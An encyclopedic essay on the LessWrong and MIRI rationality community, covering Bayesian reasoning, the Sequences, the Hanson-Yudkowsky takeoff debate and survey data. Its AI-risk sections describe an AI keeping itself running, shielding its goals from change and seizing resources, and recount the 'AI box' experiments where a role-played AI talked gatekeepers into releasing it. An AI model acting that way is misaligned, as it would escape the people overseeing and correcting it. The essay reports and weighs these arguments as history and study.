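# The rationality community around LessWrong and MIRI, and how outside academics assess it

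## The rationality community and the ideas needed to follow it

The rationality community is a loose network of people who draw on probability theory, psychology and philosophy to try to reason more accurately and act more effectively. It formed around the online forum LessWrong and a handful of related blogs, and its largest offline presence is in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of its members think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life, and much of the community's work concerns that danger.

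Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, and the economist Robin Hanson were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006. According to an account on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Those posts, known as the Sequences, remain the community's shared reading.

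The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is older than LessWrong; Yudkowsky founded it in 2000. Its staff worked for years on the mathematics of safe AI and now prioritize policy and public campaigning. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. Lightcone Infrastructure, another Berkeley nonprofit, runs LessWrong. Effective altruism is a separate movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others. It shares many people with the rationality community, but plenty of people in each do not identify with the other.

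The community has no membership list, and people inside and outside it disagree about where it ends. Those who share the reading but not all the opinions often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". Others, the postrationalists, left because they found the community dogmatic. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres draw the boundary much more widely, treating rationalism as part of a group of ideas that also includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). The boundary matters when assessing the community's work because a judgment about one part may not apply to another. A philosopher who referees a MIRI paper is judging a few researchers, not everyone who reads LessWrong for its essays on history or nutrition, and a journalist's report on life in Bay Area group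 houses is not evidence about a theorem.

The community's name can also cause confusion, because "rationalism" in philosophy usually means the position of René Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), these rationalists hold that some of our knowledge or concepts are part of our nature and do not come from the senses. Descartes also held that what we know by intuition is beyond even the slightest doubt. LessWrong's users instead treat certainty as a matter of degree and think beliefs should lead to expectations about what one will observe. Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, insisted in Slate Star Codex's *Why I Am Not Rene Descartes* that the two rationalisms "share a name, nothing more".

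The blogger Alexander was answering had a better complaint than the one about Descartes. She wrote that scholars build on the work of others, whereas rationalists "think but they don't study" and so repeat old mistakes. Alexander replied that scholarship is one of the virtues in the community's founding documents, and pointed to a member who cited fifty-seven journal articles in a post on productivity. This is good evidence that some rationalists read a great deal, but weaker evidence that they answer the specialists they read or accept their corrections.

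### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

In a guide for new users, LessWrong's lead moderator defines rationality as a property of how people reason, and calls one process more rational than another if it more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. Much of the practice is putting numbers on beliefs. Where most people would call something extremely unlikely, a LessWrong user would put its chance at 1% or lower. Philosophers call such a number a credence, or degree of belief. Its meaning can be partly explained through betting, since a person with a credence of 1% should regard odds of 99 to 1 as fair. Credences also have to be consistent, so someone who gives rain a 30% chance has to give no rain a 70% chance.

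Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing a credence when evidence arrives. The usual example is breast cancer screening. Yudkowsky built *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* around it, and psychologists still use the same numbers, for example in *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems* (Sirock, Vogel and Seufert, 2026). Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of the women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

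Picture 10,000 women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive as well. So 1,030 women get a positive result and 80 of them have cancer, which is about 7.8%. In symbols, with C for cancer and + for a positive test:

P(C | +) = P(+ | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(+ | C) × P(C) + P(+ | not C) × P(not C)]

= 0.80 × 0.01 ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

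The expression P(C | +) means the probability of cancer given a positive test. The 1% is the prior probability and the 7.8% is the posterior. A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it (80 divided by 9.6). This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8.3 to 99. If she then took a second test whose errors were independent of the first, the 7.8% would be the new prior, and another positive result would raise it to about 41%. Rationalists use "updating" to mean moving from prior to posterior in this way each time new evidence comes in.

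The prior strongly affects the conclusion. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a coronavirus test that catches 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of healthy people. A positive result means a 2% chance of infection when 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and an 81.6% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 do.

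Yudkowsky remarks that priors are true or false like any other answer, and that one can check them against reality. He is right about breast cancer, where people can count the cases, but a prior for an event that has never happened is much harder to check. Bayes' theorem requires consistency but does not supply the priors. Two people can therefore apply it correctly to the same evidence about AI and still reach very different conclusions, because they started with different priors or disagreed about how strongly the evidence points.

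### Why people get this wrong

Most people who first meet the screening problem answer something near 80%. They confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test, and they neglect the base rate, the 1% chance of cancer before the test. Psychologists call an error that pushes many people in the same direction a cognitive bias. Yudkowsky reports that only about 15% of doctors solve the problem, citing studies published between 1978 and 1995. In a newer study, Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 86 people, 30 of them physicians, and between 65% and 93% of the answers to each problem were wrong. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than students, though specialists and senior doctors did better than junior ones. The physicians came from only two hospitals, so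 the comparison is rough.

This idea comes from the research programme of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reviews the programme's best-known puzzles. In one, subjects read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of political protest. Some 80 to 90% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be so, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Likewise, each detail added to a story about the future makes it easier to picture but cannot make it more probable.

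From the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer led a countermovement. He argued that much of the trouble comes from how researchers present the question, and that people reason far better with counts of cases (80 women out of 100) than with percentages. The evidence for this is strong, but Yudkowsky notes that even with counts, only about half of people reach the right answer. Sirock and colleagues found that tables and diagrams also help. After training, their 66 students averaged about 5.5 points out of 6 with a table or diagram, against 4.3 with the formula alone. This disagreement matters to a community that set out to train better reasoners because, if Gigerenzer is right, some apparent defects in people's reasoning can be fixed by presenting the problem differently.

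### From belief to choice

Credences alone don't determine what to do, so rationalists also use expected utility, the standard measure in economics and decision theory. An act's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the value to you of each possible outcome (its utility) by its probability, then adding up the results. The best act is the one with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when an act is also evidence about things it cannot cause, and MIRI's researchers have their own theory about this.

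We can return to the woman with the positive test, using invented numbers. Suppose an untreated cancer counts as a loss of 1,000, a treated one as a loss of 200, and a follow-up examination that never misses a cancer as a loss of 10. At a 7.8% probability of cancer, doing nothing has an expected loss of 78. The examination has an expected loss of about 26, which is 10 for the examination plus 7.8% of 200. She should have it, although she is probably healthy. Before the test, when her probability was 1%, doing nothing had an expected loss of 10 and the examination had one of 12, so it would have been better not to have the examination.

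An improbable outcome can justify action if it is bad enough, and the community's concern with AI relies on this reasoning. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that a superintelligence built without a solution to alignment would pose such a risk. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A sceptic can accept this arithmetic but dispute the 1% estimate. Some philosophers also distrust any method that lets a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweigh everything else.

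LessWrong's interests in rationality and AI were connected from the start. According to the LessWrong guide, Yudkowsky founded the site partly because he hoped that training in rationality would help people think about AI. Many readers thus learned from him both the argument about AI and how to weigh arguments. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than agreement among people who had reached it separately, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

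### How journals and forums judge work

An academic who wants colleagues to take a result seriously normally submits it to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. The editor may reject it at once. Otherwise two or three specialists referee it, in philosophy usually without knowing who the author is. They judge whether the argument works, is new and matters enough to publish, then advise the editor to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. In philosophy this can take a year or more. Referees give much of their attention to how the author describes what others have said about the problem, which objections still stand, and what the paper adds. After publication, the work faces a slower test, as other researchers cite it, build on it, attack it or ignore it. Referees miss errors and can be unreceptive to unfamiliar topics, and citation counts measure attention more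 directly than merit.

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, and they display the ones they reject, without the username, so that others can check their decisions. Readers then vote posts and comments up or down. The votes an author receives add up to a score called karma, and authors with more karma have more voting power. According to the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors set out on the site, a strong vote counts for 1 point from a new user, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, and 16 from a user with 500,000. On comments, readers can vote separately on whether they want to see more of something and whether they agree with it, so a good argument for an unpopular view can still be voted up. Readers post criticism publicly within hours, and the author can answer it or concede.

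Weighted voting has critics within these circles. The EA Forum adopted the system from LessWrong, and a contributor there argued in *Revisiting the karma system* that giving extra voting power to the users with the most karma multiplies groupthink, because they tend to be the most active and so are probably the most committed. Defenders answer that experienced users have better judgement and are less likely to be trolls. Both sides could be right, since weighted voting may be quite good at finding careless work but rather bad at finding a mistake that the whole readership shares.

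Academic journals and LessWrong both expect authors to know earlier work, but not the same work. The LessWrong guide asks newcomers to respond to arguments already made on the site and to know the main concepts of the Sequences, much as speakers at a mathematics conference expect their audience to know calculus. Raemon, a member of the site's team, told one newcomer on LessWrong's welcome page that a lot of academic work "isn't really the right fit here" because it lacks background assumptions about how to reason that the community cares about. A journal referee could make a similar objection to a LessWrong post whose author knew the Sequences but not decades of journal articles.

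Readers and academic referees also judge originality differently. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the Sequences was standard positions, 25% was ideas that a reader could find elsewhere by looking hard, and 15% was original, though he also saw originality in how he had selected the ideas and fitted them together. Alexander has described the Sequences as a "cleverly presented version of Philosophy 101" and added that they astonished him when he first read them, even though he already had a philosophy degree. That is high praise from a reader, but a referee would ask mainly about the 15% that Yudkowsky considered original.

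Work can be interesting and well made without being important, just as a chess problem can be ingenious and flawless but matter only to chess players. Some philosophers see the rationality community's work in roughly this way, enjoying it but doubting that it matters. Whether they are right depends partly on what the work is supposed to matter for. A specialist in decision theory can judge well whether a MIRI paper is new and whether it meets the known objections. But that specialist may have no more authority than anyone else on whether solving the paper's problem would make a powerful AI system safer, because that is a question about machines. Most of the people who have thought longest about that question belong to the community whose work is in dispute.

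## From building AI to warning about it, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute, which took the name MIRI in 2013, gives its original goal on its history page as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", nearly the opposite of its present aim. The founders called the arrival of such an intelligence the Singularity. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Both descriptions are accurate, because in 2000 Yudkowsky added friendliness to a plan that was mainly about speed.

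### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky told the story himself in a series of essays in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997 that building a superintelligence was right. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same and no choice matters. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let U stand for how good an act would be if it does. The difference in expected utility between building a superintelligence and not building one is then

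p × [U(build) − U(don't build)] + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is zero for any value of p, so one can act as if life were certainly meaningful. Humans have failed for 2,500 years to work out what the meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to find it. A superintelligence would also understand morality better than humans do, so it would do the right thing.

Cases in which nothing matters do drop out of the calculation, but the calculation rests on the mistaken assumption that any mind that discovered what was right would be moved to do it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had confused what people mean by "right" with a logic that would compel any mind. He had therefore left out the possibility that things might matter a great deal to human beings even though no argument would make an arbitrary machine care about them, in which case a superintelligence could be a disaster.

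Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, had pointed this out to Yudkowsky in a mailing list exchange in December 1998. He objected that very intelligent humans can be very wicked, and that recognizing what is good differs from being motivated to do it. He proposed building strong moral drives into a superintelligence, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wrote that programmers should make the AI look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of values, because they would get the values wrong. He warned that a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. So he already believed that a badly specified value could be catastrophic, but he thought the remedy was to specify no values at all.

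Yudkowsky began to have doubts in 2000. He recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, probably would, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project Atkins might regret, so he began working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI. By June 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design document on how to build a benevolent mind. But he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and the institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money. In July 2001 it launched its own programming language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

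Yudkowsky harshly criticizes his own thinking in this period. He admitted a 10% chance of having been wrong, then 20%, and each time he revised his reasons for the same plan. The method in which the community later trained people carries a similar risk. A person can adjust their credences a little with each new piece of evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires, and never reconsider whether the plan based on their old credences still makes sense.

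Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002, while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot needed a physical effect that was neither intelligent nor evolved but still forced events towards a particular outcome. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce improbable results, so he looked for what all three had in common. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he calls such a thing an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An AI of this kind needs a model connecting possible actions to possible outcomes, and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. The model doesn't restrict what the utility function can be, so the same machinery with a different function would steer the world towards a different outcome. He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled everything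 within its reach with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes how he stopped trying to build AI. He decided that he was not ready to write code and should say so, although this lowered his status among people who wanted to build general AI. He no longer thought that being more careful than rival projects was an excuse to go ahead, since even the best available project could kill everyone. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that someone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful project would probably lose. Another reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both points are good, and people who work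 on AI safety still disagree about how to weigh them.

Yudkowsky wrote this account about six years after the events, and he admits that he is unsure of their order and even of the years. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final realization in 2003. But the 1998 exchange confirms his starting position, and the 2001 design document shows his views partway through the change. He changed his mind because he had a new concept of what an AI would be, not because of an experiment or the behaviour of any actual AI system, so the case for danger was from the start an argument about machines that nobody had built.

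### From SL4 to LessWrong

Yudkowsky did much of this thinking in public, on a mailing list called SL4 that began in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", his term for the most startling ideas about future technology. Members argued about whether AI would be safe by default. Some doubted that a superintelligence would be dangerous if its makers kept it sealed off from the world, so in 2002 Yudkowsky ran two "AI box" experiments. In each, he played the AI, a volunteer from the list played the gatekeeper, and they typed messages to each other. Both gatekeepers let him out. The experiments showed that a person could talk a determined volunteer into releasing the AI, but Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could examine how he did it.

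Yudkowsky found many of the discussions on the SL4 mailing list exasperating. According to LessWrong's history page, he tried to teach people there to use Bayes' theorem, failed, and largely withdrew to work on AI safety alone. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided that he first had to teach the reasoning skills the work required. By April 2003 he was telling the list that he planned a book on rationality to attract talented people to the Singularity Institute. Instead, he wrote hundreds of posts for the blog Overcoming Bias, starting in November 2006.

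Overcoming Bias had closer connections with universities than LessWrong later did. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of contributors that includes several academic philosophers, such as Bostrom, Michael Huemer, Guy Kahane and Rebecca Roache. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts moved to LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Robin Hanson's personal blog. Anyone could write for the new site. In July 2010, a user called Roko posted its most notorious thought experiment, Roko's basilisk. The site's traffic peaked between 2011 and 2013 at more than 15,000 page views a day.

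### What the Sequences teach

Yudkowsky's posts range over evolution, quantum mechanics, ethics and the psychology of belief, but a few ideas run through nearly all of them.

One of Yudkowsky's ideas is that a belief should tell you what to expect. Suppose two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both expect that a tape recorder left there would pick up vibrations and that nobody had the experience of hearing it. Since they expect the same observations, they are arguing about the word "sound". The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s went further and held that a statement about the world is meaningless if no observation could support or undermine it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks a spaceship that flies too far away for us ever to detect it still exists, because the simplest physics that fits our observations implies it.

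Another is that minds are physical. Thoughts and feelings are things brains do, and brains are made of the same particles as everything else. In 1997 Yudkowsky had thought that consciousness could not arise from computation and must depend on unknown physics, possibly involving loops in time. He came to see this as typical of a bad kind of explanation, which replaces one mystery with another but leaves people feeling they have learned something.

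If minds are physical, then something in the brain causes our philosophical puzzles. The most distinctive teaching of the Sequences follows from this: some questions should be dissolved rather than answered, which means explaining which process in the brain makes them seem like questions. For example, people who know Pluto's size, orbit and composition can still feel that they have yet to find out whether it is really a planet. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the brain uses something like a central unit for the category, which each property switches partly on or off, instead of storing every connection between a thing's properties. When the known properties point in different directions, the unit is neither clearly on nor clearly off, and people experience this as a missing fact about Pluto.

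Yudkowsky treats free will in the same way. In his account, before a brain knows which action it will take, it must represent several actions, mark them as ones it could take, and compare their results. The sense that the future is open is what this search feels like to the brain doing it, and it would feel the same if physics fixed the result in advance. As psychology this is a sketch, since he reports no experiments showing that brains work this way, but it explains the cause of the puzzle specifically enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

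The last idea is that people can train themselves to be less biased. Yudkowsky's example is his younger self, who was very good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but never looked as hard at his own. He asked whether the evidence allowed him to believe a conclusion he liked, but whether it forced him to believe one he disliked. Psychologists call the second habit motivated scepticism, and because of it, skill at refutation can make a person's beliefs less accurate. Knowing this is easier than acting on it, and on this point the Sequences mostly offer advice and examples rather than measured results.

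Yudkowsky took much of this from elsewhere and usually named his sources. His view of probability comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated it as an extension of logic in which a probability describes a reasoner's incomplete information rather than a property of the coin or die. The research on bias comes from Kahneman and Tversky, and the mathematics of cause and effect from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His picture of human nature comes from evolutionary psychologists, especially John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom he also cites in an academic chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that evolution gave us particular desires that helped our ancestors reproduce, rather than a general desire to have descendants. For example, people like sugar because sweet things were once scarce and nourishing, and they go on liking it even when it makes them ill. On this view,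 human values are the product of an unusual history, and there is no reason to expect a machine with a different history to share them.

### The original argument for AI risk

By 2008 Yudkowsky had most of the parts of an argument that the community still uses. Bostrom gave two of its premises their present names, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, in 2012. Written out, it goes like this:

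1. **Intelligence explosion.** An AI that is better than people at designing AI could design a better one, which could design one better still. Its abilities might therefore grow from human level to far beyond it in a short time. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965.
2. **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so becoming more intelligent would not by itself make an AI good.
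3. **Instrumental convergence.** Whatever its goal, an AI would usually achieve more of it by staying in operation, protecting the goal from changes, and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008.
4. **Fragility of human values.** What people care about is complicated, and a goal that captured most of it but left out one important part could still lead to a world that we would find worthless.
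5. **Conclusion.** Unless its makers have solved the hard problem of giving it the right goal, the first superintelligence will probably have a wrong one, will take the resources people need to live, and will be too powerful to stop.

A simple thought experiment supports the second premise. A superintelligence could be designed to choose whichever action it predicts will produce the most happiness. If one step were changed so that it chose the action it predicts will produce the least, it would predict and plan just as well, but with the opposite goal. This makes it hard to deny that high intelligence is compatible with very different goals. But it shows only that a malevolent or indifferent superintelligence is possible. It doesn't show how likely people are to build one, which the fourth premise has to establish.

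Yudkowsky illustrated the fourth premise with a dispute he had with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which he describes in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard had suggested that programmers could train an AI to recognize happiness from facial expressions, voices and body language, and then have it pursue what it recognized. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard found this absurd, since a machine with superhuman powers of recognition would surely not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that the training examples would fit many different concepts, and the machine might end up pursuing one its makers never had in mind. It could understand what they had meant and still have no reason to pursue it. Hibbard was right that a very capable AI could tell the pictures from happy people, but his reply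 wrongly assumed that this ability would determine which of them it pursued.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for AI in case people can't write down their values correctly. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act where those wishes agreed. This moves the difficulty to defining the extrapolation, which someone still has to do. The proposal is quite close to what Bostrom had recommended in 1998, and very different from telling the AI to find the correct answers by itself.

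The argument's urgency comes mainly from the first premise. If AI improved slowly, in many places at once, people could notice a machine with bad goals and correct it while it was still weak. An AI that went from harmless to unstoppable within days or weeks would leave no time for that. Hanson attacked this premise.

### Hanson against a sudden local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). At the start, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to make the next, and emerge only when it can undercut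 nearly every industry on Earth. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the reader that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. If a small group with the right idea could ever get far ahead of the rest of the world, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of makers and users accumulates, not just a few brilliant ideas.

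Hanson supported this by listing what determines how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It is smaller when competitors buy from one another, share standards, and can copy what leaks out. He argued that farming and industry spread widely because information leaked, and that it leaks more easily now. He still expected AI to transform the economy. In a later restatement, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicted a shift to much faster growth that would take roughly a decade, giving ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal alignment problems.

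Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a condition he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive, but the people using them had the same brains as before. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own code would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He also thought farming was the wrong comparison and human intelligence a better one.

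Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much each improvement an AI made to itself would help it make the next. Suppose an improvement of size 1 enables a further improvement of size k, which enables another of size k², and so on. If k is 0.5, the total is 2, and if k is 0.9, it is 10. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Engelbart's team evidently had a k well below 1, as does every firm that depends on the rest of the economy for most of its progress. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to have a k above 1, though physical limits would eventually end the growth. Hanson replied that he could not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

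Neither could settle this with the evidence they had. Yudkowsky gave a good reason why Engelbart's failure tells us little about machines that redesign themselves and why k might be higher for them, but that reason doesn't provide an estimate of k. In a later round, which Hanson published as *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky complained that everyone can choose a different analogy, and that Hanson insisted on farming and industry as the only true one. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky's own comparison with the human brain is also an analogy, and it rests on a single case. Hanson at least proposed conditions that observers could check as AI developed, such as how quickly rivals copy each other's advances. Yudkowsky has since claimed that events favoured him over Hanson.

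Even if Hanson was entirely right, his objections refuted only part of the argument. He gave reasons to doubt that one small project would suddenly overtake everyone else. But premises 2 to 4 also apply to a world in which thousands of companies gradually hand over their work to machines with slightly wrong goals, and that could end badly too. A gradual change would give more warning and more chances to fix mistakes, which weakens the case for putting everything into one institute's design for a friendly AI. The two men also disagreed about what such a project would mean for everybody else. Hanson worried that people who expect one winner will treat the race as total war. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky denied that he was declaring war on anyone and wrote that people are happier when they steer their own lives.

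### Did LessWrong need philosophers?

Many of these subjects belong to academic philosophy, but Yudkowsky had a low opinion of how philosophers handled them. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a philosophy blogger who became the institute's executive director later that year, told LessWrong's readers that they had more allies in universities than they knew. He argued that LessWrong's main positions had been standard for half a century in a movement called Quinean naturalism.

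W. V. Quine taught at Harvard and was one of the most influential philosophers of the twentieth century. Descartes and many after him had hoped to justify our knowledge of the world on foundations more secure than science itself. Quine thought nobody could do this. He argued that all we have to go on is the stimulation of our senses, and that we should study scientifically how people get from that to a theory of the world. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. Using science to examine science would be circular if the aim were to convince someone who doubted all of it, but Quine only wanted to use our best current beliefs to correct the rest. Yudkowsky defends his own view in the same way when he describes the brain as a lens that can see its own flaws.

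An example from Plato shows the difference from more traditional philosophy. Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and returning what you owe. Socrates asks whether it would be just to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Everyone agrees it wouldn't, so the definition fails. Many philosophers still test definitions against their intuitions about cases. Quineans ask why we should trust those intuitions, and some study the psychology that produces them.

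Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the resemblance might be real but did not matter. He compared rejecting a free will that escapes physical causes to grade-school arithmetic, and getting that far did not make a school of philosophy interesting to him. He wanted to see a philosopher take a question and show which algorithm in the brain gives rise to it. Outside LessWrong, he had seen this only in the work of the computer scientist Gary Drescher, though he had heard rumours that it was also in books by Daniel Dennett that he had not read. He said that Quineans used much the same skills in their daily work as other philosophers, not the skills needed to find out what a brain is computing. He added that the institute could not hire them without retraining them, and that it did not need them as allies because it was not trying to reform philosophy.

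In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), Muehlhauser complained that philosophers look backwards too much, trust their intuitions without knowing how brains produce them, and spend their time refuting positions they should simply abandon. He estimated that 95% of philosophy was of no use to him. He thought even David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion had not got as far as the debate with Hanson. But he also wished that Yudkowsky would write in standard academic form, with short articles, ordinary terms and proper citations. His reason was that readers can't follow or check an argument when they have to learn a private vocabulary first.

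A professional philosopher commenting under the post as "djc", whom readers took to be Chalmers, supported him. djc thought it was healthy for people at LessWrong to ignore professional philosophers, since isolated groups make mistakes but also find new ideas. He wanted the good ideas to reach philosophers. He had sent Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, to five of the world's leading decision theorists, and those who answered had not understood its main idea, which he thought was because the paper was not clear enough.

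Muehlhauser had the better case. Yudkowsky was right that agreeing on basic assumptions shows little about whether someone's work is useful, and probably right that most philosophers would have needed retraining before they could help design an AI. But he also argued that LessWrong's readers had little to gain from philosophy, and he couldn't have known that without knowing the literature. Dennett, a student of Quine's, had published a book on free will in 1984 that explains why creatures that deliberate see their options as open. In 1739 David Hume had traced our idea that causes compel their effects to a habit of the mind. Yudkowsky may well have added something by writing in the language of algorithms, which neither of them did, but philosophers before him had already asked what makes a question arise.

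Yudkowsky's own history also counts against him. A philosophy student told him in 1998 that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and he took about four years to accept it. Muehlhauser had another example. He thought the 2004 proposal did not distinguish between two kinds of extrapolation: working out the means to what people already want, and working out what they would come to want after reflection. Yudkowsky answered that he had known of a similar distinction since 2001 and had left it out because it confused people. That may be true, but a referee would have asked him to include it.

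Some of the work began to reach academic readers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for a Cambridge handbook, and Yudkowsky's chapter on friendly AI appeared with a reply from the philosopher Colin Allen. But the most thorough outside criticism of the institute in these years came from the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, who published it on LessWrong in 2012.

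## Who belongs, how they live and who pays, 2009 to 2026

LessWrong was near the height of its popularity when Karnofsky published his criticism there, and Scott Alexander had by then surveyed its readers twice. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Alexander began the tradition and other users took it over when he stopped. Since 2022 the organizer has been a user called Screwtape, who also helps people run rationalist meetups. Alexander has a separate survey for readers of his own blog, which he called Slate Star Codex until 2020 and has called Astral Codex Ten since 2021. These are the numbers of people who answered:

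| Year | LessWrong census | Survey of Alexander's blog |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | |
| 2011 | 1,090 | |
| 2012 | 1,195 | |
| 2013 | 1,636 | |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | | 8,077 |
| 2019 | | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,982 |
| 2025 | | 5,975 |

The number of responses to LessWrong's surveys depends on publicity at least as much as on membership. The count was highest in 2016, although the forum was well past its peak, because that year's organizers tried to reach people who had left for other sites. In December 2023, mentions on two podcasts brought in about as many responses as a banner on LessWrong's front page. The count halved in 2024, when Screwtape advertised less.

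Respondents are also self-selected. In 2024, 41% of them had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages, and 27% had written a post that reached the front page. The site's ordinary visitors have probably done neither. The surveys therefore best describe the most committed readers, though some patterns are too large and steady to be explained by who happened to answer. Between 88% and 92% of respondents were male at birth in 2022, 2023 and 2024, even though the number of respondents rose from 186 to 558 and then fell to 279.

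### The people who answer

Respondents to the 2024 survey were 32 years old on average. *2022 Survey Results* gives an average of 27 from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016, and compares this stability to that of a college campus, where new students replace those who leave. Since then, either fewer young people have joined or more of the older ones have stayed. About half of the 2024 respondents lived in the United States, and 78% were non-Hispanic white. Seven in ten had at least a bachelor's degree, and 9% had a PhD.

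About 58% of respondents worked in or studied computing, including 15% in AI. Only four gave philosophy as their field, and eight were academics who teach. So when LessWrong's readers vote on a post about decision theory or ethics, few are likely to know the literature that a journal referee would.

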